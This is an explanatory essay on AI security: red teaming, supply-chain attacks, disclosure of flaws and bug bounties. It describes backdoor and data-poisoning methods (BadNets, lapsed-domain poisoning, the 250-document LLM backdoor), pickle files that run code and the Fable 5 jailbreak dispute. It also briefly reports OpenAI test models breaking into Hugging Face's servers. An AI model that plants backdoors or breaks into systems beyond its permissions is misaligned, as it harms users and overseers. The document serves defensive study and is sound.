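Sinha and colleagues conclude from their comparison that people should treat AI red teaming as a specialised form of security red teaming, much as security teams absorbed the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. Attackers will use a weakness in either the model or the software around it, so a red team that tests only one of them isn't imitating an attacker. Extending existing rules, tools and reporting channels should also be cheaper than building new ones. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, similarly treats the practice as part of ordinary testing and evaluation, which software engineers have used for more than forty years, and tells AI specialists to build on existing methods.

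Sinha's group answers the objection that AI differs in kind from other software because many of its weaknesses have no known fix. They reply that security specialists already live with such weaknesses. Specialists can't fully remove Spectre, a family of flaws in the design of modern processors, or replace the insecure protocol that directs traffic between networks on the internet, so they block known attacks and add layers of protection. This is a good reply and suits prompt injection well, but it also means a red team's report on a model should lead to changes in the whole product, since nobody can promise to repair the model itself.

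The institute has an interest in the outcome, since it runs one of the reporting channels that it wants AI developers to use, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. Sinha's group argues that even if AI systems differ in kind from software, they have the same kind of vulnerabilities, because adversaries take the easiest path to either. This argument doesn't cover harms that involve no adversary, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a person in distress or an image generator always draws women as secretaries.

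Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research point out that somebody has to decide what counts as harmful before a tester can look for it. AI companies mostly make that decision in private, as social media companies did when they began removing offensive posts. The social media companies relied on their own engineers, who often underestimated the abuse of women and minorities, and AI companies could repeat the mistake. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4, but most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in policing online content. Gillespie's group therefore wants social scientists to help study red teaming and more kinds of people to take part in it.

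They also worry about the testers, who may spend their days reading and viewing disturbing material. Most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological support, and managers at one of them gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Security red teams have little experience of this problem because the material they handle, such as stolen passwords, isn't usually disturbing.

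Majumdar and colleagues want to broaden red teaming further, in the spirit of the Fort Leavenworth school. Their red team would include lawyers, ethicists and managers. It would begin before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and would follow the product until its retirement. This would deal with the late start that Ren's group found. But a red team with so many duties is hard to tell apart from general risk management, and outsiders would learn even less than they do now from the statement "we red-teamed the system."

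The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans. Sinha's group advises security teams to consult psychologists about emotional harm and virologists about biological weapons, and Microsoft already tests for both attacks and accidents. They still disagree mainly about who should lead the work and what to call it. It would probably help to reserve "red teaming" for tests with an attacker and to give tests of ordinary use their own name, staff and budget. A product would need both kinds of test, and a company could no longer use a good result in one to imply that it had done the other.

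Red-teaming results would be hard to compare even if the practice had a clearer name. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that AI red teaming had no established best practices, and some researchers doubted that it had to be adversarial. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) suggests attacking each model with and without its safeguards to show how much they contribute. It also suggests measuring how much testers have to alter a prompt before it gets through. The testers who attacked four leading models in July 2026 made their results somewhat more comparable by using identical conditions for all four. But they were testing the models' safeguards, and a security red team would also have looked for a way around them.

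## Securing the supply chain of data, models and code

An attacker can get around a model's safeguards by tampering with something its developers took from someone else. Hardly anyone builds a whole AI system alone. A shop that wants to sort customer reviews into positive and negative will usually download a model that a volunteer adapted from a company's larger model, which was trained on strangers' web pages.

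### From web page to application

At each step in the life of such a model, people rely on others whose work they can't fully check.

| Step | Whom people trust | How an attacker could abuse the trust |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer compiles a dataset by listing the addresses of millions of web pages or pictures | The owners of the sites | Publish harmful material where the maintainer is likely to find it |
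| A company downloads the material, perhaps years later, and trains a base model | The maintainer, and whoever owns the addresses by then | Buy a lapsed address and put something else there |
| A volunteer gets the base model from a hub, a site for sharing models, and trains it further on reviews | The company and the hub | Upload a base model with a backdoor |
| The shop's engineer loads the volunteer's model with free software and puts it online | The volunteer, the hub and the software's makers | Hide a program in the model file or in the software |

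The engineer has probably never heard of the dataset's maintainer, but a mistake by the maintainer can still reach the shop. Much of the trust also depends on one hub, Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's servers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Backdoors that pass the tests

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a neural network in *BadNets* (2017), 43 years after the Air Force team planted one in Multics. They considered a customer who pays an outsider to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out examples. To pass that test, the attacker's network must do well on ordinary inputs and fail only when a chosen trigger appears.

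Gu and colleagues built such a network to recognise US road signs. They added doctored pictures to its training data so that it would classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the sign had a special sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on pictures without the sticker fell by less than 1%, so the customer would have found nothing wrong when testing it.

The backdoor also survived retraining. When the researchers retrained the network to recognize Swedish road signs, the new version did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. Many developers save money by retraining someone else's model, but they can't count on retraining to remove a backdoor. Ken Thompson's compiler had posed a similar problem for programmers who rebuilt their software from clean source code.

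### Poisoning data from outside

The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the training, but an outsider can usually only publish something and hope that a company collects it. Hundreds of papers on data poisoning had assumed that the attacker could somehow alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could be sure of altering it.

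Attackers can poison many large picture datasets because the datasets contain only web addresses and captions. Maintainers leave out the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users have to download them from the original sites. By then, some of the domain names have lapsed and are for sale. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without sending any pictures back. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

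Researchers tested the effect of replacing pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it gave a chosen image the wrong label they had picked 60% of the time. Replacing the same number of pictures could also make a filter treat a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Attackers can also tamper with training data through Wikipedia. AI developers train on snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the site within minutes. Wikipedia could prevent this by copying articles in random order, or by holding edits back until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

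Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for real attacks made through expired domains and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who served an advertisement in response to every request.

The researchers recommended cryptographic hashes to guard against changed pictures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, users can discard pictures that don't match. Linux distributions had long checked software downloads this way. Two of the older datasets in the study, first released in 2010 and 2014, also came with hashes, but nearly all the tools for downloading them ignored the hashes. The larger datasets that came later had no hashes that would have stopped an attacker. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks.

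Strict checks can discard usable data, because websites often resize or compress their pictures for innocent reasons. By August 2022, 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed since its release, so a user who required exact matches would have lost at least 45% of the dataset.

Hashes also don't protect against material that was harmful from the start, and an attacker may need very little of it. Researchers had usually measured the amount as a share of the training data, such as the 1% of messages that Nelson's group used to disable a spam filter. Large language models seemed fairly safe on the assumption that an attacker would need a certain share, because even a tiny share of their training data is a huge amount of text.

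Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

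The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern held when researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

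"Near-constant" slightly overstates the result. Souly and colleagues tested no number of documents between 100 and 250 in the main experiment, so the true minimum could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without their noticing. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. They also didn't test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and more training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. But their result does show that developers can't count on a large dataset to dilute the poison, and one person could write 250 web pages.

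### Model files that run code

Poisoned data harms people through the model's behavior. A model file in Python's pickle format can also run malicious code on the computer that loads it. For years, pickle was the standard way to save models built with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. Some of these instructions make Python look up a function by name and call it, because complicated objects can't be rebuilt otherwise. The format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can choose one that runs a command on the computer. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the model has processed any input. As with a buffer overflow, the computer treats what looks like data as instructions. The command has the same access rights as the person who loaded the model.

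Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with an index of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers in the model. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot insert one.

Safetensors keeps executable code out of the wegights file, but loading a model can still be risky. The engineer also needs a program that uses the weights to run the model. This program usually comes with an installed library, but some models have their own code on the hub, and the "trust_remote_code" setting allows the library to download and run it. Safetensors also can't protect against a backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, which is entirely in the weights.

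Developers who still need pickle files have some protection. PyTorch can block all but a short list of harmless operations, and has done so by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Hugging Face scans uploaded models for dangerous code, and according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) it is the only major hub with built-in scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a new detection tool whose developers found four examples of actual malware and reported them to Hugging Face.

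### Signatures and provenance records

Besides scanning a model for bad files, users can check its signature to confirm that they have the right one. To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of every file in it and uses a secret key to create a signature for the list of hashes that nobody without the key can forge. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the list came from the publisher, and recompute the hashes to confirm that the files are unchanged. The check fails if an intruder has replaced the model on the hub.

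Secret keys are easy to lose and attractive to thieves. In a newer system called Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account and gets a key that expires within minutes. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, which publishers can watch for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

In 1996, Microsoft introduced signatures for programs downloaded from the internet. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool's designers could build on Sigstore, an existing system for signing software, so technical difficulty explains little of the 29-year delay.

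A signature identifies a model's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the model since it was signed, but not that it was safe to begin with. If a company unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signs it, the signature will be valid and customers who check it will still receive the backdoor. This has already happened with ordinary software. In 2020 attackers inserted a backdoor into a network-management program while its maker, SolarWinds, was building it, and SolarWinds signed the program and sent it to thousands of customers.

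A provenance record covers more of a file's history, because it is a signed statement of how someone produced the file. For a program, it lists the source code and the tools and computer used to build it. For a model, it would list the datasets, the base model and the training code, each with its hash. The shop's engineer could then check that the volunteer started from the company's base model.

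Even a complete record doesn't prove that the data was clean. A sceptic can check a program by reading the source code, rebuilding it and comparing the results. Retraining a large model may cost millions of dollars and rarely produces an identical file, and no one can read billions of documents to find a few hundred bad ones. The record is more useful after somebody has found poisoned data, because it shows which other models used the same data, and their owners might otherwise never learn of the problem.

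### What developers do with flagged models

Such measures work only if people use them. In October 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar reported in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* how developers treat models that already carry a public warning. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had listed as unsafe by January 2026. Of the warnings they examined closely, most were about files that could run code when loaded.

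They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to trace adapted versions and applications.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories (code projects) |
| Projects that distribute software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
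| Models that others had fine-tuned | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Web applications hosted by Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in all four places. It had about 655,000 downloads and was in 449 repositories and 82 web applications. Others had built 24 new models from it, and only four of these models had moved to safetensors.

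Nguyen and colleagues also examined how the code used the models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and converted each into a graph of how information moves through the program. An algorithm then searched the graphs for recurring patterns that involved a flagged model. The researchers sorted these patterns into four groups: developers passed the model's name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under some condition. The conditions were practical, such as whether the computer already had a copy. None of the patterns included verifying a hash, a signature or the model's origin.

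Finally, they checked whether the code loaded the models in a way that would trigger the flagged danger. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged 553 unsafe. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed code supplied with the model to run. More often, developers had used functions without a safeguard or relied on default settings chosen by the library's makers, who don't suffer the consequences if a default turns out to be unsafe.

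These numbers measure exposure, not attacks. An automated scanner produced the warnings, and it flags files that could do harm as well as files made to do harm. The list includes YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. A model's name in a program also doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. The model mentioned most often, with 976 of the 21,313 references, was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running, so actual use could be higher.

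A high share of unsafe places was to be expected, because the researchers had selected libraries with loading methods to which the warnings could apply. Some of the 553 places are also dangerous only with older software, because the count includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that didn't specify its safeguard, and since version 2.6 such calls are protected by default.

The researchers found that nobody checked provenance, but their algorithm looked for common patterns and would have missed a check that only a few projects make. They also removed most text strings from the graphs before searching them, so they would probably have missed cases where a developer gave Hugging Face's software a hash identifying the exact version of a model to fetch. The finding shows that checks are rare in public code, though some projects may still make them.

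Even so, ordinary software has much better warning systems. Programmers who use the package collections npm and PyPI can run tools that check everything their project depends on against a list of known flaws, and GitHub can warn them automatically. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. A warning on Hugging Face appears only on the model's page, so a developer who copied the model's name from someone else's program will never see it. Nguyen and colleagues want the loading software to display the warning and ask for confirmation. By the four markers of adoption, model signing has published tools but is far from routinely expected.

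Their study also leaves out poisoned training data, the problem that Souly's group investigated. Protect AI's scanner doesn't check for it, and none of the 289 models in the close analysis had a backdoor warning.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

AI companies also depend on suppliers that have nothing to do with models. On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

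In a draft report, Cathedral wrote that the agents had accessed meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. It presented this as a national security issue because weaknesses in everyday business software had exposed one of the most advanced AI companies. It also said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

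Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems. Anthropic's fuller account appears in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The systems it then reached held some business contact details and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

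Both sides have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. But they agree that outsiders got into internal systems through software that Anthropic had bought. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post and found the problems significant. He thought outside applications with access to a company's systems were a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

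Safetensors, signatures and clean training data would not have helped here, because the agents never touched a model. A threat model limited to Anthropic's own software would also have missed the route. Anthropic switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. When the incident was first reported, neither Anthropic nor the makers named the products or described the flaws, so other customers couldn't tell whether they had been exposed.

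## Disclosing dangerous research and reporting flaws

Customers of a flawed product need to know about the flaw, but if it is published before anyone has fixed it, attackers learn about it too. Security specialists settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publication waits for an agreed period. AI researchers need a similar arrangement for flaws in models. They also have to decide what to do with research that others could misuse even though it reveals no flaw in any product.

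### From private report to public identifier

OpenAI (2025) set out the procedure for its ordinary software in a policy on CVE numbers, the entries in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can read a user's files through an app that OpenAI distributes. The report would go through these stages:

1. Private report. The researcher sends OpenAI the details, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge them within three business days.
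2. Triage. The security team checks that the bug is real and decides how serious it is.
3. Fix. Engineers write a patch, or at least find a way to make the bug much harder to exploit.
4. Embargo. While they work, the researcher keeps the details secret, and OpenAI shares them only with partners who need them.
5. Publication. Once a fix exists, the two sides agree on a date. OpenAI then publishes the flaw and credits the researcher, if the researcher wants credit.
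6. Identifier. OpenAI gives the flaw a CVE number, often reserving it during the embargo, so that customers and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw.

This policy sets no deadline for the fix. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, so a company that ignores the report can expect its customers to hear about the flaw anyway.

OpenAI's policy on numbering software flaws explicitly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report elsewhere. OpenAI also generally gives numbers only to flaws in software that it distributes, because it can repair its own servers without customers having to do anything. The models behind ChatGPT run on those servers, so jailbreaks of them would usually not get numbers even without the explicit exclusion.

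### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse it.

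The delay resembled an embargo, except that no vendor was using the time to write a patch. Readers were at risk of mistaking a machine's text for a person's, and the closest thing to a fix was software to detect such text. By November, OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought that was too low to rely on the detector alone.

OpenAI also couldn't control how long the embargo lasted. In August two researchers from Brown University published a copy of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take this as proof that the fears were exaggerated, and supporters could answer that the delay had given people time to prepare. One release can't settle that disagreement, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published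 everything in February.

### Why openness may help defenders less in AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) objected that AI researchers were borrowing their conclusions about openness from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but they argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research. They proposed weighing several factors:

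- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well attackers and defenders can each put it to use
- how many people would look for a solution after publication
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it

When a browser has a flaw, its maker can usually write one patch and send it to every user within days. No similar patch exists for a program that imitates people's voices. If the method is published, people can learn that a telephone call from a relative may be fake, but nobody can send out an update that makes millions of them hang up. A fraudster needs only the program, while defenders would have to change habits and institutions, which takes years.

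Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is strongest for research that creates a new capability, such as writing fluent text or copying a voice. It is weaker for research on flaws in AI systems, because some flaws have technical fixes. For example, when Carlini's group warned dataset maintainers about lapsed domains, most of them added checks. Published attacks have also helped defenders by showing that some image defences didn't work. Secrecy would have left those defences in use. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors allow for such cases, so their argument supports judging each kind of result separately more than it supports a general rule of secrecy.

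### Who accepts reports about models

A researcher who finds a flaw in a model that people already use may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no reporting channel for 96 of them, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address.

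Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, or 18% of all 264 companies and 29% of the 168 that had a reporting channel. Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies placed each kind of flaw in scope, meaning the company would treat a report of it as valid, or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
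| Model extraction (copying a model without permission) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the few times that policies mentioned that kind of flaw. The 27% for jailbreaking is three acceptances out of 11, so one company changing its mind would move it by nine points. Most of the 48 companies took no position on jailbreaks. The paper also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination in places, but the counts support the figures in the table. But the gap between three out of 11 and nine out of 10 is too wide to be explained by one or two borderline cases.

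The companies' interests probably explain much of it. A company that loses a copy of its model bears the loss itself, and Google states in its policy that it accepts such reports to protect intellectual property. When someone uses a jailbreak to plan an attack, the victims are usually other people.

A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code on a user's computer. Many other companies take reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, two bounty platforms that have added AI flaws to their submission forms. These companies may accept such reports, but a researcher can't know whether they will before doing the work.

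Companies that welcomed reports of AI flaws often paid at least as much for them as for ordinary flaws. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Policies also changed long after the research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but according to Piao and colleagues, no company invited reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest policy they found that mentioned AI, published by Tripadvisor in December 2018, listed attacks on its AI systems as ineligible. By the four markers of adoption, there are published policies for disclosing AI flaws, but disclosure isn't yet a routine expectation, since more than a third of the companies they studied had no channel even for ordinary bugs.

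### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a model for dangerous answers usually break the company's terms of use, so they can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the 120 that did not. Together, that is about 54 companies, or a fifth of the companies in the sample.

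A promise of safe harbour may also not cover the testing that needs it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that promise safe harbour. When they do, a researcher who reports a jailbreak can't be sure of protection.

Without a proper channel for reporting a jailbreak, Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in October 2025. He described a method that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details blacked out, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, knows people at several AI companies. He has found that they listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

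### One flaw in many products

Reporting gets harder when a flaw affects several companies. The same jailbreak may work on models from different developers, and each model may be built into dozens of other firms' products. Whoever finds the jailbreak often doesn't know whose models those products use.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and the systems differed in what they counted as a flaw. Google, for example, sorted attacks through prompts into four categories, accepted three in its security programme, and sent complaints about content elsewhere.

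The survey covered twelve prominent systems rather than a random sample, and reporting is probably harder at the companies it left out. Companies that received a tick for public disclosure may also still restrict what researchers publish. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws found through its general security bounty, but forbids them to mention a flaw to anyone until it gives written permission.

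To reduce the duplicated work, Longpre's group built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 people at 32 organisations. It has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. The finder can choose which developers, databases and coordinators should receive the report. Anyone can use the form to report any flaw, including one that involves no attacker. It directs people who find child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities and does not collect the material itself. Only one of the 12 older systems gave guidance on such material.

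FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses to handle software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with every affected developer and supplier. They can also issue CVE numbers. This gives AI researchers the help of an organisation that has spent decades persuading competitors to work together on flaws they share.

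The flaw-reporting system was only a demonstration when it opened on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that the system delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach any other organisation, the finder still has to download the report and send it. Better forms also can't make a company act, and a developer that excludes jailbreaks from its own programme may also exclude one reported by CERT/CC.

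### Bounties and silence

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws. It covers prompt injections that take over a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways to bypass its account controls.

An injection has to work at least half the time to qualify. This means the company can reproduce it, but an attacker can benefit from an injection that works much less often. If an attacker sent 1,000 users of such an agent an injection that worked one time in ten, it would take over about 100 agents.

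OpenAI's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs occasional private programmes for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. It may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and that it could take specific steps to fix. Excluding trivial jailbreaks is reasonable, because thousands of reports of a chatbot swearing, or repeating something that any search engine would find, would make it harder to find the few that need an emergency response.

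OpenAI and Anthropic both run private bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and their work is then graded against criteria they can't see. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, and Anthropic's forbids researchers to reveal flaws, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent.

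Some secrecy is easy to defend. An early Anthropic bounty asked researchers to attack unreleased filters so that the company could repair them before anyone relied on them. A working method for extracting weapons instructions could also do irreversible harm if it became public. But a permanent secrecy requirement, unlike an embargo, prevents a researcher from ever telling the public that a flaw existed, and may prevent them from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. The developer can then cite its bounty as evidence of outside testing while deciding what outsiders learn about the results.

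Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about a flaw. They want companies to accept reports all year and publish their grading criteria. Eventually, they want an independent body to receive, grade and pass on reports, as CERT/CC does for software. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for their developers, but their proposed terms are close to what OpenAI already offers people who find ordinary bugs.

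### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 used the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards to make it safe for the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of its safeguards.

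Amazon first told Anthropic about its finding, as coordinated disclosure requires, according to the Fortune article *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic now needed permission before giving access to any foreign national, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

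*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of the day. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. Axios also reported that at least five other companies had called officials, so Amazon may not have been the only one to raise concerns.

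The dispute was mainly about how serious the finding was. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, Anthropic called the finding a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 40 security leaders soon signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

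Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, three of them from other companies, and the signatories of the letter had already made a similar point. On the public evidence, the finding was less serious than the order implied. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the government may have had other information.

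The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters; Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, DW). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on procedures for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls.

The order may also make companies less willing to share findings. Under coordinated disclosure, a developer has time to judge and fix a flaw before others act on it. In this case, the government imposed controls three days after the model's release, with no agreed measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Companies now know that reporting a flaw in a competitor's model to the government might get that model taken off the market, and developers have a new reason not to disclose flaws in their own models.

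### A scale for jailbreaks

Security specialists rate software flaws on a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

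An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker discover or obtain it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

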